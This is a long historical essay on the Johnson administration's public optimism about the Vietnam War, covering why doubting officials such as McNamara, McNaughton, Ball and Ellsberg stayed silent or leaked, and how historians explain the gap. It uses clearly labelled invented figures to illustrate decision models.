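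The optimism of 1967 is hardest to defend if we accept the administration's own theory of the war. McNamara had warned in July 1965 that the outcome might depend on American endurance. If so, officials had good reason not to tell Hanoi that they were thinking of giving up, but they also had to prepare Americans for a long war. Bundy had wanted to tell the public that the war would not be quick, and in October 1966 McNamara had urged Johnson to prepare openly for a longer one. Instead, Westmoreland told Americans that the end was coming into view. When the fighting grew worse, they had less reason to believe the next official who asked them to be patient.

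## Why officials with doubts stayed silent

Johnson's 1967 campaign of public optimism about the war depended on the silence of officials who did not believe it. Some argued with him in private but never in public, and others softened even what they told him in private. They stayed silent because they wanted to keep their influence, felt loyal to the President, or had built careers on being trusted with secrets. Several also believed the war would get worse if they left.

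### McNaughton's diary

John McNaughton, McNamara's closest aide on Vietnam, kept a diary in 1966 and 1967. His eldest son inherited it after McNaughton died in a plane crash, and historians began using it only around 2011. McNamara's biographers William and Philip Taubman describe the diary in Bunk's excerpt from *The War Hawk Who Wasn’t*. According to the diary, McNamara said in April 1966 that he wanted to give the order to get the troops out of Vietnam "so bad that I can hardly stand it". He had urged Johnson to send tens of thousands of troops there nine months earlier.

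McNamara's one outburst to a sympathetic colleague is weak evidence of a settled opinion, but he said similar things elsewhere. That November he told a group of Harvard professors that he didn't know of "a single square mile of Vietnam that has been pacified". Graham Allison, the graduate student who took notes, thought he was "the most dovish principal in the government".

According to Basha i Novosejt, McNamara's friends recognised that he did not press his views on President Johnson "with the force that he does with his old friends". In 1966 he argued for negotiations and against the bombing more strongly than he had dared before. But Philip Taubman concludes in Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life* (2025) that McNamara "never could summon the nerve" to tell Johnson to quit Vietnam.

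McNamara was still holding back in November 1967, when he sent Johnson a memorandum advising him to stop the bombing. In a cover note, he explained that he had not shown it to Rusk, Rostow or General Wheeler because his views might be incompatible with the President's. Johnson then asked him to brief the outside advisers who were about to review the war, without mentioning the memorandum or his own opinion.

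McNaughton held back with McNamara in a similar way. The Pentagon Papers had given him a reputation as a hawk, but Hixson (2011), reviewing an article based on McNaughton's diary, accepts that he was a convinced dove whose job sometimes kept him from arguing for what he believed. McNaughton wrote in the diary that the eventual loss of South Vietnam was inevitable. He also wrote that much in government depends on "subordinates taking hints and carrying out the mood of the President", according to the *Conclusion* of Basha i Novosejt's book on McNamara. If McNaughton softened his advice for McNamara, and McNamara then softened his own for Johnson, their memoranda would be less gloomy than either man's opinion. Their offices' files contain more doubt than most of the government's, but they probably still understate how much the two men had.

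McNamara may have influenced the public debate indirectly. In February 1966, Senator Robert Kennedy questioned the direction of the war and suggested a coalition government for South Vietnam. McNamara had spoken to Kennedy at least five times in the days before. He told the press that Kennedy had mentioned the statement but that they hadn't discussed the details, which Basha i Novosejt finds implausible. Even if McNamara helped shape the statement, the public heard it as the opinion of one of Johnson's rivals and could not know that the secretary of defense shared it.

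### The effectiveness trap

The best-known explanation for this kind of silence is in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968). Thomson had worked for five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House, leaving in 1966. He wrote that an official's greatest asset is his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that makes people listen to him. An official who fights the prevailing policy too often loses it, so he is tempted to give way on the present issue in order to be effective on a later one. Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap, and thought it kept people from speaking out inside the government as well as from resigning in protest.

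A simple comparison shows how the trap works, though Thomson did not use numbers. Suppose an official can make an all-out protest only once. Let *p* be the chance that protesting now would change the policy, *q* the chance he expects to have if he waits for the next good moment, and *s* the chance that he will still be in a position to protest then. Waiting looks better whenever *s* × *q* is greater than *p*.

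The figures below are invented. In them, *s* is always 80 percent, and the official judges his present chances correctly but is too hopeful about the next occasion.

| Occasion | Chance of success now (*p*) | Chance he expects next time (*q*) | Value of waiting (0.8 × *q*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% | 24% | Wait |
| Second | 15% | 25% | 20% | Wait |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 16% | Wait |
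| Fourth | 5% | 10% | 8% | Wait |

Each decision to wait is sensible if the forecast behind it is right. But on the second occasion his chance is 15 percent, not the 30 he expected, and a new forecast leads him to wait again. If he leaves office after the fourth occasion, he will never have spoken out, and he will have given up the 20 percent chance he had at the start. Had he known then that his chance on the second occasion would be 15 percent, he would have valued waiting at only 12 percent and spoken out at once.

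Officials with doubts had plenty of reasons to expect a better moment to raise them. At a dinner in January 1965, Thomson privately confessed his worries about bombing North Vietnam to one of the administration's most senior members. The man told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would come to power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave before anyone could carry out the plans. The bombing began within weeks. Over the next year, Thomson and others who shared his doubts kept telling themselves that they would "be in a conference in six months". In the spring of 1966, McNamara and McNaughton agreed that the government had to re-examine its aims in Vietnam, but McNamara thought neither Rusk nor the President was ready.

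Thomson believed that the real chances of changing policy were falling, because everyone who had taken part in a decision had a stake in it, and after several decisions a change of mind meant repudiating all of them. He thought the last good opportunity had come in 1964. But the trap does not depend on falling chances, since an official whose chance stayed at 10 percent, and who always expected 20 percent next time, would also wait forever. The odds did not fall steadily either. In March 1968, a month after McNamara left the Pentagon, Johnson limited the bombing and refused most of the generals' troop request.

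Waiting can also be the right choice. Suppose that on each occasion the official is still in office, his quiet work does as much good as an 8 percent chance of changing the policy. Allowing for the risk that he loses his job, four occasions add up to 8 + 6.4 + 5.1 + 4.1, or about 24 percent. That is more than he would get from speaking out at the start, so he should stay even if the perfect moment to speak never comes.

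McNamara seems to have reasoned this way. Basha i Novosejt writes that by 1967 he felt obliged to stay while the war lasted and while he believed he could hold back more drastic military action. He had some reason to believe he could. He had argued hard against sending the 200,000 extra men that Westmoreland wanted that spring, and Johnson never sent them all. But Johnson was also restoring bombing targets that McNamara had rejected, and McNaughton noted in his diary that his boss had suffered a "diminution of power, of influence".

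In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their organisation is going wrong can leave ("exit") or object from within ("voice"). He argued that people who believe they are preventing something worse find it harder to leave as the organisation's conduct deteriorates, because there is more to prevent. An official with doubts about a war may therefore feel more obliged to stay as it grows.

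### George Ball, the licensed dissenter

George Ball, the under secretary of state, is the obvious counterexample, because he objected repeatedly and kept his job. In November 1961 he warned Kennedy that the United States might end up with 300,000 men in Vietnam, and Kennedy called him "crazy". According to *Best & Brightest* in The American Conservative, Ball then concentrated on Europe and gave only occasional advice about Vietnam, much as Thomson's trap would predict.

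Under Johnson, George Ball stopped holding back. Between May 1964 and May 1966 he wrote more than 20 papers for circulation inside the government, attacking the bombing, the domino theory and the belief that American troops could win. In July 1965 he told Johnson that nobody could assure him that the United States could beat the Viet Cong, however many hundred thousand foreign troops he sent. Bill Moyers, Johnson's press secretary, recalled that the President valued the papers because they challenged his thinking.

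Thomson thought the administration had domesticated Ball. His colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time for his views. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and let his colleagues feel they had given withdrawal a full hearing, while the escalation continued. Moyers, who also had doubts, received the same treatment. The President is said to have greeted him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted how much dignity he had drawn from his own White House employer calling him "my favorite dove".

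The timing of the decisions in July 1965 supports Thomson. Johnson had apparently decided to send the troops at least four days before Ball argued for withdrawal in the Cabinet Room, although Johnson might still have changed his mind.

Hirschman discussed Thomson's essay in his book and argued that an official who settles into the role of house critic loses influence. Leaders pay more attention to criticism when they fear the critic will resign, but the house critic has in effect promised not to resign in protest. His colleagues can also predict what he will say and discount it in advance.

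Ball's papers did have some effect, though slowly. Moyers credited Ball with helping to turn him against the war, as did former secretary of state Dean Acheson and McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford. Acheson and Clifford both advised Johnson after Tet. When Ball left in the autumn of 1966, Senator William Fulbright, the war's leading critic in Congress, worried that Johnson would hear fewer opposing views.

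Ball supported the war in public while opposing it in private, which his friend Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist, considered unforgivable. Ball's experience suggests that an official could be very blunt with Johnson and keep his position as long as he did not voice the same objections in public. Officials who feared that any strong objection would end their influence may therefore have been too cautious in private, though they were probably right that objecting in public would end it.

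The administration used doubters to defend the war. According to Thomson, officials thought doubters were best able to reassure sceptical intellectuals because they understood the doubts. One of his White House colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954 and was deeply sceptical, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations for the war. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of Quakers and clergymen. In 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

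### Loyalty, clearances and careers

After leaving the Pentagon in 1968, McNamara told Life magazine that there was no higher loyalty in Washington than loyalty to the president. Philip Taubman points out that McNamara's oath as secretary of defense was to the Constitution, but he was dismissive of the idea that it came first. Basha i Novosejt argues that out of loyalty McNamara omitted information that Congress needed to oversee the war.

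McNamara knew he was helping to mislead the public. In 1965, when Johnson was sending the Marines to Da Nang, Johnson suggested that McNamara might announce them as a "security group" or something equally bland. McNamara objected that people would accuse them of "falsifying the story", but he went on helping Johnson to obscure what the troops were for.

In November 1966 McNamara told the Harvard professors why he thought a secretary of defense should keep quiet. That May he had given a speech in Montreal arguing that Americans were too inclined to treat security as a purely military problem, and many admirers took it as a public break with Johnson's policy. He now called the speech "an immature act" and a luxury, although he said he wasn't sorry he had made it. His job was to manage a department and keep "the lid on Vietnam", and he thought he could not inspire men to obey orders while casting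 doubt on the reasons for them. This is a serious argument for staying silent in public with hundreds of thousands of troops in the field, but a weaker one for withholding his doubts from the senators who voted to fund the war.

Below the cabinet, loyalty was a condition of employment. In *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, an extract on his website, Daniel Ellsberg calls this "the unbreakable rule of the executive branch". He writes that powerful men would not confide in an adviser who might ever challenge their policies in public, "in any forum at all". In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he adds that people with security clearances have often spent a lifetime proving that they can keep secrets. They fear losing their jobs, but they have also come to see being trustworthy as part of who they are, and they can lose sight of their duties as citizens.

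The clearances could also keep people quiet after they left the government, because a former official who hoped to be called in again had a reason not to denounce the people who might call. After Ellsberg's leak, a former adviser urged the government, in a letter in the CIA's files, not to respond by canceling outsiders' clearances. The adviser had not looked at a classified document for many months, and doubted that the economist Thomas Schelling and several other well-known professors had either. But the government could call them in "at a moment's notice" while their clearances were current.

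Ellsberg thought that secrecy also changed how officials treated people without clearances. In Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010), he recalls warning Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that high clearances would eventually make him stop listening to outsiders, because he would keep wondering whether they would give the same advice if they knew the secrets. Kissinger would come to deal with an outsider only "from the point of view of what you want him to believe". If Ellsberg was right, officials could start misleading the public without deciding to, because they already had to watch what they said to anyone without a clearance.

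Other officials tried to avoid the subject altogether. Ellsberg told the interviewer Harry Kreisler that he saw enough of Vietnam on a research trip in 1961 to decide to stay away from it "bureaucratically, for the rest of my career if I could", but he joined the Pentagon to work on it three years later. Early in 1965, an older colleague on the White House staff advised Thomson to "steer clear of the whole Vietnam mess".

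During the Second World War, some American diplomats reported frankly from China on the failings of the Nationalist government, and Senate committees publicly condemned them for it after the communists won. Thomson writes that the memory of this discouraged career diplomats from reporting candidly on the weaknesses of Diem's government and the strengths of the Viet Cong. Frederick Nolting, the ambassador in Saigon until 1963, also discouraged such reporting by refusing to sign off on the cables, and doubts withheld for either reason never reached the files in Washington.

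### McNamara's departure and long silence

Decades after he left the Pentagon, McNamara wrote that he still could not say whether he had resigned or been fired. *Rethinking 'McNamara's War'*, published by the History News Network, says Johnson clearly fired him, and Basha i Novosejt agrees. Johnson had lost patience with McNamara's doubts and suspected him of encouraging Robert Kennedy to run for president. But if Johnson had simply dismissed him, McNamara might have joined Kennedy and denounced the war. Making him president of the World Bank was safer, because the bank's president is an international civil servant and may not take part in domestic politics.

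McNamara said almost nothing in public about his doubts until he published *In Retrospect* in 1995. According to Taubman, McNamara did not resign sooner because he was loyal to Johnson, believed that a communist victory would spread communist influence in Southeast Asia and beyond, and feared that his resignation would give "aid and comfort" to North Vietnam. These reasons and the World Bank's rule might also explain his silence for some years after he left office. But Johnson died in January 1973, Saigon fell in April 1975, and McNamara left the World Bank in 1981, fourteen years before he published the book.

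McNamara's later silence probably had more to do with shame than with duty, though that is hard to prove. Osnos, who edited his memoir, says that Leslie Gelb, the director of the secret study, came to believe McNamara could never bear to read it. When the memoir appeared, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lessons in Disaster* (2009), many furious readers condemned McNamara for admitting that he had lost faith in the war by 1967 but had stayed in office and defended it. According to McNaughton's diary, McNamara had lost faith at least a year earlier. McNamara wrote in the memoir that he could and should have done more to shorten the war. He added, "I did not see how to do so at the time."

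Jacqueline Kennedy, the late President's widow and a friend of McNamara's, had learned from him that he opposed the war. The Spectator's *Did Robert McNamara know Vietnam was unwinnable?* quotes his account of a dinner at her New York apartment, where she beat on his chest and demanded that he "do something to stop the slaughter!"

### Ellsberg's decision to leak

Ellsberg had also kept quiet for years. By his own account in *Secrets*, he spent three years from 1964 helping to fight a war he had believed from the outset was doomed, though for about a year he hoped for some kind of success. In 1965 he volunteered to go to Vietnam for the State Department. He evaluated pacification and walked with American patrols, and he writes that the Vietnamese became real to him there, which made it intolerable to continue a hopeless war.

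After Daniel Ellsberg came home from Vietnam in 1967, he spent two years trying to change the policy from inside. He briefed senior officials, advised presidential candidates and, early in 1969, helped Kissinger review the options. He had already broken the insiders' rule at least once, in March 1968, when he leaked the dispute over enemy numbers to the reporter Neil Sheehan. Later in 1969 he gave up on changing the policy from inside, and in October he began copying the secret study now known as the Pentagon Papers, with help from Anthony Russo, a former colleague at RAND.

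Ellsberg first gave the copies to Fulbright, hoping for Senate hearings. Fulbright did not release them, and Ellsberg turned to the *New York Times* in 1971. When the courts ordered newspapers to stop printing the study, he gave copies to other newspapers, about nineteen in all. He had expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. Prosecutors brought twelve charges against him, carrying up to 115 years, but the judge dismissed them after it emerged that people working for the White House had committed crimes to silence him.

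In the terms of the earlier comparison, Ellsberg had concluded that *q*, the chance he would have later as an insider, was close to zero. He also had 7,000 pages of documents as evidence that officials had misled the country. A former analyst who said this without evidence would have been one more critic of the war. McNamara did not need the documents, because people would have believed him about his own advice.

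Ellsberg's friends and colleagues also punished him for the leak. Some of McNamara's former associates crossed the street to avoid him. Of the thirty-six people who had worked on the study, only Ellsberg gave it to the press. In *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, another extract on his website, he argues that keeping a wrongful secret is the most common way of taking part in wrongdoing. Any of the many people who know could expose it, he writes, yet typically "no one tells".

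### Whether resignations would have mattered

Moyers thought that if Ball had resigned in protest, he would have made headlines for a day or two and then lost all his influence over Johnson. Hixson goes further, arguing that neither McNaughton, McNamara nor even Johnson could have done much by 1965, and certainly not by 1966, because the country was by then too committed to the war and to its own idea of world leadership. Fulbright's televised hearings in early 1966 gave distinguished critics a national audience, but the war went on for years. In August 1967 McNamara described the limits of bombing to the Stennis subcommittee, which then called for more bombing.

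The Taubmans reply that if McNamara had bluntly told Johnson to quit Vietnam and then resigned in protest, "thousands of lives might have been spared". They cannot prove this, but many lives were at stake. The war killed some 58,000 American servicemen, about 20,000 of them before 1968, and far more Vietnamese. Even if Hixson is right that nobody could have saved South Vietnam, a secretary of defense who shortened the war by a year would have saved many lives.

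Johnson also seems to have thought McNamara's opposition would matter. He took some trouble to move McNamara to a job where he would have to keep quiet, which would have been unnecessary if a protest meant only two days of headlines. McNamara had more authority on the war than Ball or Fulbright. People called it "McNamara's War", and Johnson could hardly have dismissed him as uninformed. A group of officials protesting together would have been harder still to ignore, but McGeorge Bundy, Ball and Vance left the administration one at a time in 1966 and 1967, without a public protest.

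McNamara might also have misjudged what would happen if he left. He stayed partly to restrain the generals, but Johnson replaced him with Clifford, a supporter of the war who turned against further escalation within weeks of taking office. Tet and the threat to the dollar contributed a good deal to that change, so a new secretary in 1966 might not have done the same.

Moyers and Hixson both measure a protest by its effect on Johnson's policy. McNamara's silence also kept information from Congress and the public. If he had given Congress the same odds he gave Johnson in January 1966, Congress might still have passed the war budget, since many members supported the war. But they would have voted knowing those odds, and so would the citizens who elected a new Congress that November.

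## Deceit, self-deception or deliberate choice: how historians explain the gap

Historians mostly agree that the public heard a more hopeful account of the war than McNamara and many of his colleagues gave one another. They disagree about what officials believed when they sent more men and bombers. Some think officials expected each step to work, in which case much of their public optimism was an honest mistake. Others think officials expected only to postpone defeat, which would mean they misled the country about the purpose of the escalation as well as its results. Still others think officials deceived themselves or one another.

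### Stumbling in, or choosing to stay

The best-known case for an honest mistake came from the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had worked in Kennedy's White House. In a 1967 passage reprinted in Gelb and Betts's *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), he called the war "a triumph of the politics of inadvertence". In his account, presidents made a series of small decisions, and each reasonably thought his own step was "the last that would be necessary". Nobody had wanted a land war in Asia, so Schlesinger thought it unfair to look for guilty men. This became known as the quagmire thesis. Schlesinger opposed the escalation, but his thesis was favorable to Kennedy.

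Ellsberg attacked it in 1971. To see the war as "a tragedy without villains, war crimes without criminals, lies without liars", he wrote in a passage that Time quoted, was to support deceits that had served several presidents. He thought presidents had read accurate forecasts, knew that their next step would probably not win the war, and took it because it would put off losing. Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, reduced this to three rules, which he thought would reproduce the main decisions to escalate between 1950 and 1968:

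1. Do not lose South Vietnam to the communists, or appear likely to, before the next election.
2. Unless Rule 1 requires it, do not take any of ten drastic steps. The list runs roughly from bombing South Vietnam or Laos, through bombing the North, sending combat troops and mobilising the reserves, to invading the North and using nuclear weapons.
3. Keep the risk of defeat, "or public expectation of eventual loss", as low as possible for the next six months. If the risk is still serious, break as few of the prohibitions as will reduce it. Within those limits, improve the chances of winning eventually, and never appear to give up on victory.

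In 1965 advisers and aid could no longer keep South Vietnam from collapsing, so Johnson bombed the North and sent ground troops. He did not call up the reserves, although McNamara had advised it. Ellsberg called this pattern a "stalemate machine" because each president did enough to avoid losing but not enough to win, and Hanoi matched the effort.

Ellsberg inferred these rules from what presidents had already done, so their fit with the history is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Rule 1, taken literally, also fits July 1965 poorly. Johnson had won a landslide eight months earlier and would not face the voters again for more than three years, so this was probably the point in his presidency when losing Vietnam would have done him the least political damage. In his 1970 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Ellsberg had given a version that fits better: no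 president wanted to be in office "when the red flag went up over Saigon". Johnson could have felt that way at any point in his term, especially with the Great Society still before Congress.

### Why a 10 percent chance beats withdrawal

While working on the secret study, Ellsberg noticed that advisers in 1961 often defended a plan as the only one with any chance of winning, or the only one that ruled out a clear defeat soon. They did not estimate how large the chance was or how bad failure would be. In *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (1999), Ellsberg argued that such advice is rational only for someone who values victory at 1 and defeat at 0, recognizes no stalemate or degrees of defeat, and ignores cost.

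Such a person values a plan with a chance *p* of victory at *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. A plan that would kill many people and has a 10 percent chance of victory is worth 0.1. Withdrawal means certain defeat and is worth 0, so the person prefers the plan. They would still prefer it if its chance of victory were one in a thousand, or if it killed ten times as many people.

But on its own, this model predicts a bigger war than the one presidents fought. Someone who cared only about victory would pick the plan most likely to achieve it, and the generals kept proposing larger plans. Ellsberg's rules for a crisis suggest a different way to score outcomes, in which defeat before the next election scores 0 and anything else, including a stalemate, scores 1.

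The figures below are invented. They assume that victory is worth 100 units more than defeat, counting prestige, allies and everything else.

| | Withdraw | Limited escalation | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of eventual victory | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of avoiding defeat before the next election | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Cost in lives and money, in the same units | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Score if only victory counts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
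| Score if only avoiding early defeat counts | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score if costs count (chance of victory × 100, minus cost) | 0 | −30 | −50 |

A president who weighs the costs withdraws, and one who cares only about victory fights an all-out war. One who cares only about avoiding an early defeat finds an all-out war and a smaller one equally good, so under Rule 2 he chooses the smaller one.

He may also face the same choice repeatedly. If he follows the same rule each time and escalates four times, with a 10 percent chance of victory on each attempt, he will have spent 160 units on a victory worth 100, with about a two in three chance that he still has not won.

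This is how a president can be pessimistic in private and still escalate. A report that South Vietnam is about to collapse makes the next step more urgent, and a warning that the step will probably fail does not make withdrawal look better. The rules also explain why a president would want good news in public. If he announced that his plan had a 10 percent chance of success, people would expect to lose, and under Rule 3 he must prevent that.

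McNamara's memoranda only partly match the pattern that Ellsberg found in 1961. In November 1965 McNamara gave Johnson the odds of a stand-off and the likely number of deaths, and still recommended sending the troops. Johnson therefore did not lack estimates of the war's likely toll.

A president who weighed the costs could also have reached the same decision if he thought defeat would be terrible enough. In the example, limited escalation beats withdrawal once victory is worth more than 400 units. We cannot tell from his choice alone whether he ignored the costs or thought the stakes were enormous.

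### A system that did what it was built to do

Leslie Gelb, who had directed the secret study, thought the presidents believed the stakes were enormous. In his book with the political scientist Richard Betts, he argued that America's foreign policy in Vietnam failed but its way of making decisions worked. They gave three reasons:

- Presidents consistently pursued the goal that nearly everyone shared, which was to contain communism.
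- They compromised between people who wanted to do more and people who wanted to do less, and stayed near the centre of opinion.
- They considered virtually all views, and made almost all the important decisions "without illusions about the odds for success".

On this account, presidents restrained escalation. Gelb pointed out in 1971 that advisers promised victory only if the president accepted their largest proposals, and that presidents almost never did. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit every target in North Vietnam in the first eight weeks of bombing, but Johnson released the targets over four years. He hoped that Hanoi would eventually tire and negotiate. Gelb thought this hope came partly from disbelief that a small, poor country could hold out indefinitely against the United States.

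Gelb disagreed with Ellsberg mainly about motive. He accepted that presidents worried about elections, but thought they fought on mostly to protect American prestige and prevent a larger war elsewhere, as most Americans then wanted. He said Ellsberg had believed the same thing well into 1967. The records of 1965 partly support Gelb: McNaughton put reputation far ahead of every other aim, and Rusk argued for protecting it in the July meetings. But officials had reason to write about national security rather than votes, so even if Ellsberg was right, they probably would have understated the electoral motive in the files.

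Gelb and Betts also found that the gap began before Kennedy's presidency. On 17 June 1952 Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, said privately that it was "futile and a mistake to defend Indochina in Indochina". The next day he announced that the tide was "now moving in our favor". In November 1954 his successor, John Foster Dulles, privately put the chances of saving the situation at no more than one in ten. Five months later he told the public that the problems were not "insoluble". These examples make it hard to blame the gap on the personalities of Johnson and McNamara alone.

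Gelb went further in a preface to the 2016 edition, writing that hopeful public statements often reflected hopeful classified ones, and that officials were duping themselves as much as the public. That fairly describes some periods, but not 21 December 1963 or October 1966, when McNamara had just written Johnson a much bleaker account than the one he gave reporters.

Whether the system worked also depends on whom we count as part of it. Presidents may have made their decisions without illusions, but members of Congress voted on the 1966 war budget without knowing how little confidence McNamara had in it. A policy can stay close to the centre of public opinion partly because the government has influenced that opinion. Gelb answered that Fulbright's hearings and many newspaper reports had made the hard facts public, and that most people still supported the war. This is a good answer about the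 general state of the war, but Fulbright and the reporters could not tell the public that the secretary of defense agreed with them.

### Self-deception and bad advice

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that officials had deceived themselves before they deceived the public. In an essay on the Pentagon Papers in The New York Review of Books in November 1971, she noted that the intelligence agencies had been accurate for years and that their reports had made no difference. She blamed the government's aim, which was to convince various audiences that the United States was the greatest power in the world, not to gain territory or profit. Because "the goal was the image itself", she argued, officials had little need to know about Vietnam.

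Arendt argued that liars usually come to believe their own story after other people do. She illustrated this with a medieval tale about a sentry who sounds a false alarm as a joke, then runs to the walls with everyone else to defend the town. She thought officials in Washington had deceived themselves first. They were so sure they could manage public opinion that they counted on being believed and stopped paying attention to facts, including the fact that many people did not believe them. She thought their habit of turning everything into options and percentages helped them ignore the facts.

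McNaughton's memoranda fit Arendt's argument well, because in them he lists audiences and plans how to look like a "good doctor" if the patient died. McNamara fits it less well. In October 1966 he attached three studies of the bombing's failure to his own memorandum, which suggests he had not stopped noticing facts. Arendt had also read only the paperback edition of the Papers, which contained a small part of the study. And she was too quick to conclude that the government never really persuaded its audience, since Johnson's campaign of late 1967 seems to have worked briefly.

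H. R. McMaster, a historian and Army officer, blamed particular men for failing to tell one another the truth. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) he argued that Johnson wanted to protect his domestic programme and preferred advisers who agreed with him. McNamara gave him a strategy of gradual pressure and kept the generals' objections from getting a proper hearing. The Joint Chiefs doubted the strategy would work, but rivalry between the services divided them, and they never confronted Johnson together. They also let Congress keep thinking the war would be smaller than the chiefs themselves expected.

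McMaster's argument is strongest about Congress. Johnson himself did hear some very blunt estimates. At a White House meeting on 22 July 1965, General Wallace Greene, the commandant of the Marine Corps, told him the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. *Misadventure Revisited* (Betts, 1983) adds that some of Johnson's civilian advisers dismissed the generals' gloomiest figures as a ploy to get more freedom of action and protect their reputations if things went wrong. Even if the generals had been more candid and been believed, the result might not have been withdrawal, because most of them wanted a bigger war.

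McMaster was mainly concerned with the advice Johnson received. The other writers disagree on three points about what officials believed.

| | What leaders expected when they escalated | Was the optimism between crises sincere? | Did reports from the field deceive them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger | This step would probably be enough | Yes | Yes, along with wishful thinking |
| Ellsberg | The step would put off defeat but probably not win | Yes, for a time | Yes, after each escalation, because public optimism had distorted the reports |
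| Gelb and Betts | A long stalemate, with some hope that Hanoi would give in | Sometimes | Sometimes, but rarely for long |
| Arendt | Probably failure, which they put out of their minds | They had deceived themselves | No, they ignored accurate intelligence |

### What officials expected when they escalated

Schlesinger's case is strongest for Kennedy's first increase in advisers and aid. In a reply to Gelb in December 1971, Schlesinger pointed out that the Viet Cong had only about 15,000 guerrillas in November 1961, and that defeating them seemed entirely possible for most of 1962. But Kennedy's senior advisers had told him not to expect much improvement unless he made a full commitment and accepted everything General Taylor had proposed. Kennedy did only part of this. He may have hoped it would be enough, but his advisers had not told him it would be.

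The documents of 1965 contradict the thesis that leaders expected each step to be the last. McNamara and Johnson already expected a hard war when Johnson approved the build-up in July. Late that year, Betts writes, McNamara privately estimated that the United States might need 600,000 troops in Vietnam by 1967, and that even this would "not guarantee success".

Schlesinger still argued that Johnson found it "viscerally inconceivable" that the United States could not beat guerrillas "in black pajamas", whatever his advisers wrote. That may be true, and memoranda could not disprove it. But Schlesinger also conceded that the desire to protect American prestige had mattered more than anyone's forecast of success or failure. By then little remained of the idea that presidents had gone into Vietnam because they expected each step to be enough.

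Ellsberg's version needs a smaller correction. Gelb thought Ellsberg went "well beyond the evidence" when he wrote of leaders' stark pessimism and foreknowledge of disaster. In November 1965 McNamara thought a stand-off was about as likely as not, which was gloomy but left considerable room for hope. Betts describes the choice better when he writes that leaders preferred "uncertain prospects of victory" to certain defeat.

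### Optimism between crises

Ellsberg thought that officials sometimes believed their own optimistic claims. He described a cycle in which a president escalates in a crisis, with little hope of winning, and tells the public that the new measures will work. Over the following months, officials' internal reports move closer to his public claims. The early results are encouraging because the enemy needs time to adjust, and the government enters a period of "genuine internal 'euphoria'". It adopts more ambitious goals and makes more hopeful predictions, until the next crisis.

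Gelb and Betts found a similar pattern, with many officials truly optimistic in late 1953, from 1957 to 1959, from 1962 to early 1963, and in late 1967. They also found a brief revival of optimism in the spring of 1965, before there were any results to judge, which they attribute to relief that the United States was finally acting.

The best example is 1962, after Kennedy had sent advisers and helicopters. Viet Cong activity fell, and even the enemy called it "Diem's year". Two of Kennedy's aides reported that "we are probably winning, but certainly more slowly than we had hoped". But not everyone was optimistic. That autumn the government's own task force on Southeast Asia called the war a stand-off.

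In 1967 generals who were pessimistic in private could still sound hopeful in public. Betts reports that Westmoreland and General Wheeler told Johnson that year that the war would remain an indecisive "meat-grinder" with the troops they had. They said it might last three years with 95,000 more men, or two years with 195,000 more. Johnson authorised 55,000. Westmoreland may have changed his mind before his hopeful speech to the National Press Club in November, but the public never learned of his earlier estimate, or that he had received far fewer men than his three-year forecast assumed.

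On 27 November, six days after that speech, the Joint Chiefs wrote that no new programme permitted under current policy would produce a rapid or much more visible increase in progress in the near term. They wanted Johnson to lift restrictions on the war, so they had a reason to stress how little the existing policy could deliver. Gelb and Betts found that officials who wanted a new policy were often fairly hopeful about the present, gloomy about the future without their proposal, and hopeful about the future with it. Such a paper can make its author look like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which sentence someone quotes.

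McNamara does not fit Ellsberg's cycle in 1966 and 1967, when he grew gloomier while Komer and Westmoreland grew more hopeful. The cycle describes the government's overall mood better than it describes the beliefs of any one official.

### Reports from the field

Bad reporting did mislead Washington, especially in the early years. Gelb and Betts write that in the early 1950s the French kept American observers away from the fighting, so American officers repeated what the French told them. Later the officers relied on the South Vietnamese for information. In the early 1960s General Harkins did not want defeatist reports from his officers in the provinces, and the command got rid of several lieutenant colonels who insisted that the South Vietnamese army was failing.

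But officials in Washington also rejected accurate reports. In August 1963 David Halberstam wrote in the *New York Times* that the military situation had seriously worsened. The Pentagon replied that the truth was "precisely the opposite". On 22 October the State Department's intelligence office circulated a very bleak assessment. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs protested to Rusk, who apologised for it. Two months later McNamara told Johnson that distorted South Vietnamese reports had hidden how badly the war was going. They were distorted, but he had helped discourage the people correcting them.

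Ellsberg told the Senate committee something similar in 1970. He testified that when a president starts lying, he needs evidence to back up his lies. Officials learn that it is helpful to supply that evidence and unhelpful to write down anything that contradicts it. In the end, they "poison the flow of information to the President himself". The 1967 dispute over enemy numbers only partly fits this account, because the low count misled Congress and the public more than Johnson.

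Career concerns and rivalries between services could also distort reports without any lie from the President. Gelb and Betts cite a former Air Force intelligence officer who wrote that the service could measure bomb damage very accurately from photographs, but gave more weight to pilots' claims, which often included the same damage twice. One bad evaluation could delay an officer's promotion for years, so few colonels wanted to tell a general that his air strike had failed. The Air Force also feared losing money and prestige to the Navy if it admitted that the bombing was not working.

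By 1966, though, it is hard to argue that inaccurate reports had deceived McNamara. He had the CIA's studies and soon had Enthoven's calculations, and he passed much of the bad news on to Johnson.

### What newer evidence about McNamara changes

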